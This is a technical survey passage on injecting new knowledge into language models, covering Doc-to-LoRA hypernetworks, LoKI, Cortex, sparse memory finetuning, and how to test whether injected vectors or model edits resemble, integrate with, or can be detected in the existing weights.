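Context distillation removes the text from the training examples. Two copies of a model answer the same question, a teacher with the document in its prompt and a student without it. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's, so the document's information has to come from those weights.

This normally takes a separate training run for each document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the adapter for any document. If $c$ is the document, $x$ a question, $y$ the teacher's answer, $\theta$ the model's frozen weights and $H_\phi(c)$ the adapter, the goal is

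$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. Training changes only $\phi$, the hypernetwork's weights.

The original model reads a new document once. The hypernetwork then uses attention to condense the running vectors from each layer into eight vectors per layer, however long the text is. Each of the eight supplies one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, which gives a rank-8 adapter for that layer's $W_{\text{down}}$. The system splits documents of more than about 8,000 tokens into chunks and stacks the chunks' adapters, which is equivalent to adding them. Unlike Su and colleagues, Charakorn and colleagues prepare the hypernetwork for this addition by training it on randomly split texts.

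They trained a hypernetwork of 309 million weights for Gemma 2 2B on about 3.2 million texts, most with ten generated questions each. On SQuAD, where a short passage contains the answer to each question, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Part of that score comes from what the model already knew. Measured by the share of the reference answer's words that appear in its answer, the model scored 0.185 without the passage, 0.886 with it and 0.740 with the adapter. The adapter therefore supplied about 79% of the gain from having the passage, compared with 8% for Parametric RAG on the 2025 news. This gap is very large, although the two percentages are only roughly comparable because the models and questions differ.

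Longer documents gave mixed results. The adapted model reached 86% of the in-prompt score on 2WikiMultihopQA but only 53% on QASPER, which asks about scientific papers, and 48% on MultiFieldQA. Limited adapter capacity may be one reason for losses in general, since doubling the rank to 16 raised the relative score on SQuAD from 81% to 90%. Producing an adapter took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation with 25 generated questions took almost eight minutes on 2WikiMultihopQA and did worse, at 75%.

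These quickly generated adapters can make the model worse at answering questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with a single sentence telling the model that it is a useful assistant, so the model had to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 0.201 with this sentence in the prompt, but only 0.096 with an adapter made from it. Adapters made from a chapter of an unrelated book also lowered the score, from 0.175 to 0.126, while ordinary distillation did not. Charakorn and colleagues suspect this happens because the hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the document. An operator would have to switch the adapter on only for relevant questions, or add unrelated questions to the hypernetwork's training.

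### Graph triples as training text

Adapters can also learn from a knowledge graph once software has turned its triples into sentences. An early example is *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection* (Wold, 2022). Wold wrote out ConceptNet triples as statements such as "concept is a synonym of conception", hid 15% of the words, and trained adapters to fill them in.

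The modules added as little as 2.1% to the model's size. They helped on parts of LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, mainly when Wold looked at a long list of the model's top candidates, so the right answer often moved up the list without reaching first place. The test also favored the modules. Wold points out that its questions came from the same graph as the training sentences, in similar wording, so they measure whether the model can reproduce what it was trained on.

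*Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to turn triples into adapters. For each training question, the hypernetwork receives four triples from the knowledge graph Wikidata5M, one of which is relevant, and produces a rank-4 adapter for a Qwen2.5 model. The question may require several steps, such as finding the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country.

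Prediction error fell as the adapted model got larger. On questions like those in training, each doubling in model size reduced the error by about 15% with the hypernetwork and 16% with an ordinary LoRA adapter. On reworded questions from subject areas left out of training, each doubling reduced it by about 7% with the hypernetwork, 6% with LoRA and 5% with full fine-tuning.

This small advantage may come from access to the relevant facts at test time rather than from better storage. The test questions concern triples that never appeared in training, so no adapter could have memorised them. Dhankhar and colleagues write that no method has access to the facts at test time, but they also describe the hypernetwork's adapters as conditioned on the injected facts at that time. If only the hypernetwork received the relevant fact, it had a large advantage over LoRA unrelated to model size.

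### Training selected rows of old weights

LoKI (Low-damage Knowledge Implanting) changes the original weights but tries to train only those the model needs least. It trains part of each $W_{\text{down}}$ and freezes everything else. (A different method from 2026 is also called LOKI.)

LoKI selects rows, not value vectors, so each selected part determines one output number of the layer. In the two-neuron layer, the rows are (4, −1) and (0, 1). If LoKI may train only the first row, it can change it to (8, −1), which moves the output for (2, 1) from (1, 3) to (5, 3) and leaves the output for (1, 2) unchanged. If it may train only the second row, it can't change the first output number. LoKI can therefore add new knowledge only by changing the output numbers whose rows it selects, though every neuron can contribute to those numbers.

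Wang and colleagues choose the rows in three steps, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects:

1. For each exam question, score each row by how strongly its output number affects the answer.
2. In every layer, mark the rows with the lowest scores, using the same quota for all layers.
3. Add up the marks from all questions and select the rows with the most.

If $z_j$ is the output number that row $j$ produces and $\mathcal{L}$ is the score the model gives the target answer, the score for the row is

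$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\alpha z_j)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha$$

This is close to the formula Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, but it omits the multiplication by the normal value. Wang and colleagues approximate the integral in seven steps. They use 50 questions per subject, which take about eight hours on one consumer graphics card at the speed reported in the 2026 version of the LoKI paper. Each model needs this analysis only once, whatever task it is later trained on.

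In the main experiment, LoKI trained 30% of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B to call software tools. The trained model scored 58.9% on a tool-calling benchmark, against 58.3% for an existing model that had learned from the same data through LoRA. On six tests of general ability, including mathematics, programming and trivia, LoKI's scores fell by an average of 1.2% and the LoRA model's by 16.1%. LoKI trained 563 million weights, though, compared with 42 million for LoRA. Applying low-rank changes to the same rows cut the number of trained weights by 97% and kept the average fall on the general tests to 1.3%, but the tool-calling score dropped to 57.2%.

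It is less clear that LoKI's scores identify weights the model doesn't need. When Wang and colleagues set the 1% of rows with the highest scores to zero, general ability fell by 36.7%. Doing the same to the lowest-scoring 1% still reduced it by 11.4%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems dropped from 84.5% to 57.9%. This may be because the published formula keeps the sign of the gradient, so the lowest scores can belong to output numbers with a strong negative effect on the answer's score instead of those with almost no effect.

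The equal quota may matter more than the score. In a smaller Qwen model, training 10% of rows with equal quotas reduced general ability by 8.9%. Choosing the lowest-scoring rows from the whole model, which concentrated them in a few layers, reduced it by 30.5%. Choosing the highest-scoring rows from the whole model reduced it by 39.0%, only somewhat more. A comparison with random rows under equal quotas would show how much the score contributes.

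Despite the method's name, its two training tasks, calling tools and ranking search results, teach skills rather than facts. The results show that LoKI can add a skill with little damage, but not whether the selected rows can store new facts.

### Adding neurons

Adding neurons avoids having to find weights that the model doesn't need. In 2022, Dong and colleagues used small sets of added neurons, called calibration memories, to correct facts that a model had learned wrongly, while keeping the original weights frozen.

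Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, compare new neurons directly with low-rank changes. One version of their method adds a correction $BA$ to each of the three feed-forward matrices. The other adds neurons to the gated layer:

$$\mathrm{FFN}'(x) = \mathrm{FFN}(x) + D\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(Gx) \odot (Ux)\right]$$

When one neuron is added, $G$ and $U$ each have one row, and these rows are the neuron's two input vectors. $D$ is its value vector. Low-rank changes to $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ alter the activations of existing neurons, but a new neuron leaves their contributions to that layer's output unchanged. An entry in Kformer does the same, but a new neuron stays in the model permanently. It also takes fewer weights than a low-rank change. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding one neuron to every layer takes 0.74 million weights, and a rank-1 change to every feed-forward matrix takes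 2.73 million.

Both versions learn by context distillation. The model reads a text containing the new information and writes questions that the text would help answer. It answers them with the text in its prompt, and a copy without the text learns to match the answers' probabilities. Cortex also trains the copy's running vector to match the prompted model's after each feed-forward layer, so every layer has its own target. For a series of updates, Zhang and colleagues freeze the weights trained for earlier updates and keep the old questions, but not the old texts, for further training.

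They report two measures, recovery and retention. Recovery is the share of the text's benefit that the trained model keeps without the text. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly alone, 90% with the text and 76% after training, recovery is 56/70, or 80%. Retention is the trained model's score on other tasks as a share of the original score.

In the main experiment on repeated updates, they taught Qwen2.5-14B 50 new facts one after another. At the end, added neurons had 88.9% recovery and 99.8% retention, compared with 80.6% and 97.2% for low-rank changes. Recovery was only slightly lower than when measured right after each fact's own update, when it averaged 91.3% for added neurons and 85.8% for low-rank changes.

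In the same test, ROME recovered 28.5% and AlphaEdit 22.7%. AlphaEdit had a 98.9% success rate on 2,000 CounterFact edits, but this test required the model to write out its answers, and the score also counted paraphrases and questions that depended on the new fact. Under ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a form of fine-tuning, between 86% and 91% of responses ended in repetition or hit the length limit, compared with fewer than 1% under Cortex.

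Cortex also received extra training, on old questions after every update and on general questions meant to protect its other abilities. Its series of 50 facts was short compared with the 10,000 that MEMIT wrote at once. Each update permanently added one neuron to every layer. Qwen2.5-14B has 13,824 neurons per layer, so 50 more hardly matter, but at the same rate 10,000 updates would make the layers 72% wider. Teaching many facts in one update could limit this growth, though recovery might then suffer.

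Added neurons did not always do better than low-rank changes. When Zhang and colleagues taught facts one at a time or all at once, low-rank changes had higher recovery in seven of eight comparisons. When models learned new programming libraries from their documentation, added neurons did so in six of eight. After GPT-OSS-20B learned from experience in a simulated household, recovery was almost the same with both methods, but the model kept 95% of its other abilities with added neurons and 23% with low-rank changes.

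In the programming task, recovery was also incomplete for longer documentation. When 15 libraries were taught together, with about 5,000 tokens of documentation, recovery in one Qwen2.5 model was between 66% and 74%, although retention stayed at 98% or more. Doc-to-LoRA had a similar problem with many facts. On a Qwen3 model, it recovered 95% of the benefit for a single fact, more than either version of Cortex. When it had to fit 50 facts into one adapter, it recovered only 24%, while Cortex still recovered more than 80%.

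GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model. If each expert got its own new neuron, that neuron would learn only from the tokens the router happened to send there. Cortex instead adds one shared set of neurons, $E_s$, that processes every token. Because the router's weights $g_n$ add up to one, an operator can later copy the shared neurons into every expert without changing the output:

$$\sum_n g_n E_n(x) + E_s(x) = \sum_n g_n\big(E_n(x) + E_s(x)\big)$$

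Zhang and colleagues also report that training only the feed-forward layers gave better recovery and retention than training attention as well. This supports writing knowledge into feed-forward layers, but for the reason Wang and Veitch give, it is weak evidence of where the model stored its earlier facts.

### Memory layers with sparse updates

In an ordinary feed-forward layer, a new neuron can respond to unrelated text because SiLU rarely outputs exactly zero. A memory layer avoids this by replacing the feed-forward layer with a much larger collection of key and value vectors, called slots, and using only the slots whose keys best match the input.

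*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, Meta, 2025) pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer instead of a feed-forward layer in the 12th of its 22 blocks. The memory layer has a million slots, and each token uses 32 slots in each of four separate lookups. To teach the model a new fact, training can change only the value vectors of a few slots.

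Choosing slots by use alone isn't enough, since some of them help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues look for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text rarely uses. They borrow TF-IDF, a formula from document search that gives high scores to words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

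Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch of training text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a reference sample of ordinary text (1,000), and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 2% of the current batch's lookups but appears in all 1,000 reference batches scores 0.02 × log(1) = 0. A slot with only 1% of the lookups that appears in nine reference batches scores 0.01 × log(100.1), or about 0.046, so training changes this slot and not the first.

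Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from the quiz collection TriviaQA, one at a time, using many paraphrases of a single fact in each training step. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, and sparse updates, which changed 500 slots per step. Sparse updates taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other methods. The model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse updates.

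These percentages come from a small model whose F1 score on NaturalQuestions was only about 0.14 before the new training. Lin and colleagues also used the training algorithm that worked best for each method, which was plain gradient descent for sparse updates and AdamW for the others. With plain gradient descent, one LoRA run kept an F1 score of 0.09 on the old questions, a loss of about a third. But it reached only 0.58 on the new facts, while sparse updates exceeded 0.7. Sparse updates still did better in this test, but the percentages overstate their advantage.

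The choice of slots partly explains the reduced forgetting. Ranking slots only by how often the new text used them led to more forgetting, as did training every slot the text used. Different paraphrases of a fact used different slots, but all the paraphrases and the question typically shared 100 to 500. Training fewer than that was often enough for the model to answer. For a question about how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned, 477 slots were shared, and training 25 was enough.

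The method also worked for documents. Lin and colleagues split the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions into 1,824 passages and trained on generated variations of one passage at a time, changing 10,000 slots per step. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could learn as much from these more varied texts as sparse updates did, but still forgot more.

Existing models don't have memory layers, so an operator would have to add them. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced three of its feed-forward layers with untrained memory layers, then trained these on general conversations until the model worked again. Next, they compared sparse updates with full fine-tuning as ways to teach it new facts. The model learned faster and forgot less with sparse updates, while full fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics.

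Goyal and colleagues also tried a second formula for choosing slots, which compares each slot's share of current use with its share in ordinary text. It protected old knowledge better when the new material came from SimpleQA, but slightly worse when it came from TriviaQA. They don't compare their method with LoRA. Their test of forgetting also starts after the repair, so it doesn't measure what the model lost with its three original layers. If those layers held facts, training on 20,000 general conversations probably didn't restore them all.

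## Whether injected vectors resemble the existing weights

One way to judge an injection is to compare the new vectors with the weights already in the layer. A resemblance can seem to show that the model has integrated the new knowledge. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Knowformer, drew this conclusion from a set of plots.

Zhang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-XL on RiddleSense for five epochs and kept copies of the model from epochs 1, 3 and 5. For each copy, they used t-SNE to plot the vectors that Knowformer injects into a feed-forward layer alongside the layer's own weights. In the last layer, the injected vectors mixed more with the weights in each later copy. After the fifth epoch, they also mixed more in deeper layers than in shallower ones. The researchers interpret this as injected knowledge gradually integrating into the distribution of the layer's parameters.

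The paper gives no measure of the overlap and no comparison with vectors that shouldn't fit in. It also doesn't specify whether the plots contain key vectors, value vectors or both, which matters because the two start out differently. The matrix that produces the key vectors starts with random numbers, and the one that produces the value vectors starts at zero, so every injected value vector starts at the same point, zero, whatever the graph contains. The layer's own value vectors have different lengths and directions. Almost any training, even on wrong answers, makes the injected ones longer and more varied, and so more like the layer's own. By epoch 1 the injected value vectors had already moved away from zero, but they may still have been short.

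Training a second model on shuffled answers would show how much of the movement depends on learning correct answers. If the plots contain key vectors instead, starting at zero doesn't explain the movement, but this comparison would still be needed.

### What t-SNE preserves

t-SNE tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it on the map. For each point $x_i$, it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities:

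$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It then arranges the points on the map so that probabilities calculated from the map distances match these as closely as possible.

t-SNE chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. A vector far from all the layer's weights still gets about as many neighbours among them as any other point would, and these pull it towards them on the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE cannot draw one point far away from all the others, whatever the data. On real and synthetic data, distant outliers often ended up inside the main clusters. The paper also contains a dataset made of two easily separated clusters and one deliberately placed point, and t-SNE draws the whole dataset as a single blob.

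The plots still provide some information. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. If the injected vectors had formed such a cluster at epoch 5, the plot would probably have shown it.

A shrinking gap between injected vectors and weights over three t-SNE maps is weak evidence that the real distance shrank. Biologists use t-SNE to map cells and disagree about how far to trust it. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* reports that predicting a cell's type from its nearest neighbours works consistently worse on two-dimensional maps than in higher-dimensional data. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* reports similar or better predictions from the maps, but it defends them as pictures of groups and argues that preserving the original distances may even be undesirable. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell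 transcriptomics* adds that default settings tend to misrepresent how groups lie relative to one another.

### The right vectors in the wrong places

Even a perfect map would leave out what each vector is for. The small layer from the first section shows this. Neuron 1 has key vector (1, −1) and value vector (4, 0), and neuron 2 has key vector (0, 3) and value vector (−1, 1). Now swap the two value vectors:

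| Input | Activations | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 and 3 | (1, 3) | (11, 1) |
| (1, 2) | 0 and 6 | (−6, 6) | (24, 0) |

Both associations are now wrong, but the layer contains the same value vectors as before, so their lengths, their average and any t-SNE map of them are unchanged. Similarly, swapping the value vectors that Knowformer injects for two different questions would give each question information meant for the other, without changing a map of all the injected value vectors. Resembling the existing weights is therefore not enough for integration.

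(Swapping the key vectors as well would restore the original outputs, because the order of neurons doesn't matter. What matters is which key vector belongs to which value vector.)

Injected vectors don't need to resemble the existing weights to work, either. In a gated layer, multiplying a neuron's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and dividing its value vector by 10 leaves the neuron's contribution the same for every input, but the value vector is now a tenth as long and would stand out from the others.

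### Better checks, and what to compare them with

Several checks are more informative than a map, but each needs a control, because a number such as "the average cosine is 0.05" means little alone. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

| Check | What to measure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length and cosine | How long each injected vector is, and its cosine with the most similar vector in the layer | The same figures for the layer's own vectors, and for random vectors |
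| Singular directions | How many leading directions of the changed matrix match none in the original | A random change of the same size |
| Classifier | How often it tells new injected vectors from original ones | Its accuracy on two random halves of the original vectors |
| Removal | How answers change without the injected part | Removing an equally large part of the original weights |
| Swap | How answers change when two facts exchange value vectors | Swapping the matching key vectors too |

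Random vectors are a useful control because cosines in high-dimensional spaces are hard to interpret by intuition. Muse Glimmer has 19,968 value vectors per layer, each with 6,656 numbers. If they pointed in random directions, a new random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with the most similar of them. A maximum cosine of 0.05 for an injected vector would therefore be no evidence of resemblance, while 0.3 would be far above chance.

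The classifier should work on the full vectors, not on their positions on a map. It should be tested on vectors from questions not used in training, since vectors for the same question may be nearly identical. If it cannot tell the injected vectors from the existing ones, the two groups may be alike, or the classifier may be too weak or have too few examples.

Only removing or swapping the injected part tests what it does. The closest thing to a removal test for Knowformer is a comparison of separately trained models. FLAN-T5-XL scored 78.43% on RiddleSense with Knowformer, 76.30% when Zhang and colleagues supplied the graph as a soft prompt instead, and 72.94% with neither. These scores are better evidence that injection helps than the maps are, but they don't show how a model trained with Knowformer would perform with the injection switched off or with a vector from the wrong question.

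### Injected numbers that are too large

*GiBERT* (Peinelt, Rei and Liakata, 2020) addressed a mismatch in size between injected and existing values, although it added word embeddings to BERT's running vector, not to its feed-forward weights. The injected values ranged from −1 to 1, while BERT's own were usually between −0.1 and 0.1. To keep the injected values from overwhelming BERT's, *GiBERT* multiplied them by a trained gate that started at zero.

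With embeddings based on grammatical relations, injection without the gate improved BERT's results on two of five tests. With the gate, it improved all five, though some gains were as small as 0.002 in F1. On one test with very uneven classes, 30% of the runs without the gate produced a model that always gave the most common answer, and the gate prevented this.

The results are consistent with the concern about size, but they don't isolate its effect, because the gate does more than shrink the values. It starts at zero and adjusts each dimension separately. Multiplying every value by a constant 0.1 would have tested the effect of size alone.

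### New directions in the weights

For adapters, researchers usually compare the directions in a matrix instead of individual vectors. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of separate parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The matrix maps an input along $v_i$ to an output along $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_i$. Pairs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ with large singular values have the strongest effect on the output.

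Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for strong directions that fine-tuning had added. They took the ten leading output directions $y_j$ of each fine-tuned matrix and counted one as an "intruder dimension" if

$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, u_i)| < \varepsilon$$

where the $u_i$ come from the original matrix. This may sound impossible when the original directions already span the whole space. But a vector can share its length equally among $n$ perpendicular directions and have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. That is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.012 in 6,656.

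Shuttleworth and colleagues call the equivalence of LoRA and full fine-tuning an illusion. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the RoBERTa tasks, but they changed the weights differently. Models trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions, at ranks up to 256 in LLaMA2-7B, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none.

To find out what these directions do, they changed the strength of the leading one in each matrix:

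$$W_\lambda = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_j\, y_j z_j^\top$$

Here $z_j$ is the matching input direction. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the direction. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 reduced accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the increase in prediction error on text like that used in pretraining. Weakening original directions with similar singular values, as a control, increased the prediction error. At rank 16, however, the same $\lambda$ reduced accuracy on mathematics by 15%, so the new directions can also encode part of what the model learned.

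Intruder dimensions are therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but their number doesn't reliably show which training method causes more of it. Among RoBERTa models trained with LoRA at different learning rates, those with more intruder dimensions had forgotten more (a rank correlation of 0.97). Yet full fine-tuning on a single task usually caused more forgetting than LoRA, despite adding almost no intruder dimensions. Counting them may also miss how much they contribute to the update, since *VeFA* (2025) reports that some layers have only a moderate number of intruder dimensions, but that these carry a large part of it.

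The check also misses the swap described earlier, because swapping two columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ changes the $v_i$ but not the $u_i$ or $\sigma_i$, so the count of new output directions is zero.

### When new directions appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an adapter must be before it adds an intruder dimension. For a square matrix with $p$ singular values, and an adapter whose directions are random relative to the matrix, the critical strength is

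$$\bar\theta = \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}$$

where $z$ is slightly above the largest singular value. If most singular values are small, $\bar\theta$ is close to the largest one, so the adapter has to be about as strong as the matrix's leading direction. If many are close to the largest, a weaker adapter is enough.

The general version of this formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of 9,840 measurements. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices was equally accurate, but finding that median requires measuring the trained adapter, while the formula needs only the original weights and the adapter's strength. Real adapters usually crossed the threshold somewhat earlier than predicted.

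Full fine-tuning adds so few new directions because it spreads its change over many directions, and few of them reach the threshold. A change of size 1 has a strength of 1 if it lies in a single direction, but only about 0.05 per direction if it is spread evenly over 385 directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly that many, and the strongest new direction reached about 0.5% of the threshold. LoRA has to fit its change into a few directions, so a change of the same size is stronger in each.

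Xie and Alanwar confirmed this with artificial changes of equal size. A change in a single random direction produced an intruder dimension in every matrix they tested. A change spread over 16 random directions had to be three times as strong to produce one. A change along the matrix's leading directions never did.

The resemblance depends heavily on the model and training settings. With the same recipe at rank 256, 91% of the matrices in a Mistral model had intruder dimensions, while none in an OLMo-2 model did. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%, and its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Two adapters can perform about equally well on a task but differ greatly in how much they resemble the original weights.

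Crossing the threshold can seriously damage the model. Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of the Mistral adapter, then applied either only the matrices past the threshold or only the others, keeping the total size of the change equal. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 with the matrices past the threshold and to 39 with the others. In Qwen and Llama models, the two results differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

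### Adapters made by a hypernetwork

Hypernetworks such as Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE turn a text into an adapter, and these adapters differ from trained ones in another way. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for SQuAD passages and also trained ordinary adapters on the same passages. They flattened each adapter into one vector and compared the vectors for different passages.

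| Model | Source of the adapters | Average size | Average cosine between passages | Share of the strongest common direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Training on the text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Training on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training on the text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
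| Qwen3-8B | Training on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

The generated adapters are far larger, and those for different passages are much more alike. But the last two columns are not independent evidence of this similarity. If $n$ adapters have equal size and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, the strongest common direction has a share of $c + (1-c)/n$. With 500 passages and a cosine of 0.144, this gives 14.6%, close to the 15.5% in the table.

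A direction that all the adapters share can't hold the facts of any one passage. It might instead encode a general habit, such as giving short answers, or adjust the model to the kind of adapter that follows. In SHINE, this shared part dominates, but the passage-specific part is still large. If a typical adapter has a size of 209 and 11% of its squared size is specific to the passage, that specific part has a size of about 70, which is eight times the size of a whole adapter trained on the text.

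The common part may also help explain why Charakorn and colleagues found that Doc-to-LoRA adapters made from irrelevant text worsened answers to other questions. Subtracting the average adapter and asking the questions again could test this.

Yang and colleagues compared adapters with each other, not with the model's original weights, so the table doesn't show which kind resembles those weights more closely. It does show that an adapter can work without resembling an ordinary trained one, since Doc-to-LoRA's unusual adapters still supplied most of the benefit of having a SQuAD passage in the prompt.

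### Finding an edit from the weights alone

If an edit blended into the existing weights, nobody could find it by inspecting them. Earlier detectors, such as those in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), used a model's internal activations and output probabilities, so they needed a list of facts to check. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues worked from the edited weights, without the original matrix or any information about the edit.

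ROME should be easy to detect because its change to $W_{\text{down}}$ has only one direction. In GPT-2 XL, this direction was almost the same as the leading singular direction of the edited matrix, with a cosine of 0.98. The cosine was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several leading directions.

ROME adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of the matrix it edits. In the two GPT models, over 80% of the multipliers had the same sign, so the update pushed most rows in the same direction. For one type of fact in GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose by more than 175 times its original value. In Llama 3, the signs were evenly balanced, and the rows did not become noticeably more alike.

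Youssef and colleagues then tried to read the new answer from the edited matrix. They used 600 edited matrices to train some of the model's other weights so that the model would output the answer each edit had inserted. They also tried to undo edits by removing the leading singular directions.

| Model edited with ROME | New answer read from the weights | Original output restored, best result |
|---|---|---|
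| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |

Undoing the edits required removing at most 15 directions. As a control, Youssef and colleagues removed the same directions from unedited matrices and had the models continue ordinary text. As the number of directions removed varied from 0 to 15, unedited GPT-J produced an average of 1.4 different continuations per text, and edited GPT-J produced 2.5. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.4 without an edit and 1.8 with one.

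AlphaEdit was much harder to detect. The same method recovered its new answers in fewer than 3% of cases. Restoring 64% of the original outputs in Llama 3 required removing 2,162 directions, more than half the total, from each edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which keeps changes away from the directions that the preserved facts use most. A different detector might still find AlphaEdit's changes, so these results don't prove that the changes look natural. ROME and AlphaEdit both have high success rates on single edits, so an edit's visibility in the weights is a poor guide to whether it works.

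Edits of different facts also have enough in common that a single mask can reverse most of them. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 edits to train a mask that sets chosen entries of the edited matrix to zero. On three models, removing between 4.5% and 15.3% of a layer's edited weights made the original answer once again more likely than the new one for 68% to 82% of unseen edits, whether made with ROME or MEMIT. Keeping the mask in place during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

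To test whether the mask was simply breaking the model, Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit had raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama 3.2, the mask made perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 9.6 to 10.1 in the ROME-edited model and from 10.8 to 12.5 in the MEMIT-edited model.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. A strong signal from the edited layer draws the attention of later layers, and the old answer returns when the mask weakens that signal. The mask was trained on examples of original answers, so it may have learned to favour typical answers for the ten relations in the test. But it also restored the original model's exact top prediction for 60% to 78% of unseen edits, so the model must still have contained the information needed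 to produce many of the old answers.

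## Whether the consequences of an injected fact follow

Facts depend on one another, so a model that learns one new fact and keeps all the related old ones can contradict itself. The old facts may even imply the one that the edit replaced. *ThinkEval* (2025) therefore counts an edit as deep only if the replaced fact can't be deduced from the model's remaining knowledge within a chosen number of steps.

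Suppose an editor moves Mark Twain's birthplace from Missouri to London.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| In which country is Mark Twain's birthplace? | United States | United Kingdom |
| Where was the author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* born? | Missouri | London |
| Where was Samuel Clemens (Twain's real name) born? | Missouri | London |
| Was any famous American humorist born in London? | Perhaps not | Mark Twain, if he is still American |
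| In what year was Mark Twain born? | 1835 | 1835 |
| Where was T. S. Eliot born? | Missouri | Missouri |
| What was Mark Twain's nationality? | American | Unclear |

The first two questions take two steps of reasoning, the third uses an alias, and the fourth reverses the fact. The answers to the next two should stay the same. Twain's nationality is harder to decide, because his American parents might have had a son while visiting London, or the family might have been British. The edit also leaves open whether he still grew up beside the Mississippi.

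### Which old facts should give way

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the old facts that stay fixed during an edit its "deduction anchor". A bare triple, such as one stating that Twain was born in London, doesn't specify these facts. If no old facts stay fixed, hardly anything follows from the edit. For example, nobody can infer Twain's country of birth without "London is in the United Kingdom". If every old fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit stays fixed, the result can be inconsistent. "Twain was born in the United States" and "London is in the United Kingdom" are each compatible with a birth in London, but the three can't all be true. Logic alone doesn't determine which old fact to change, so an editor could keep Twain's country of birth and change London's country instead.

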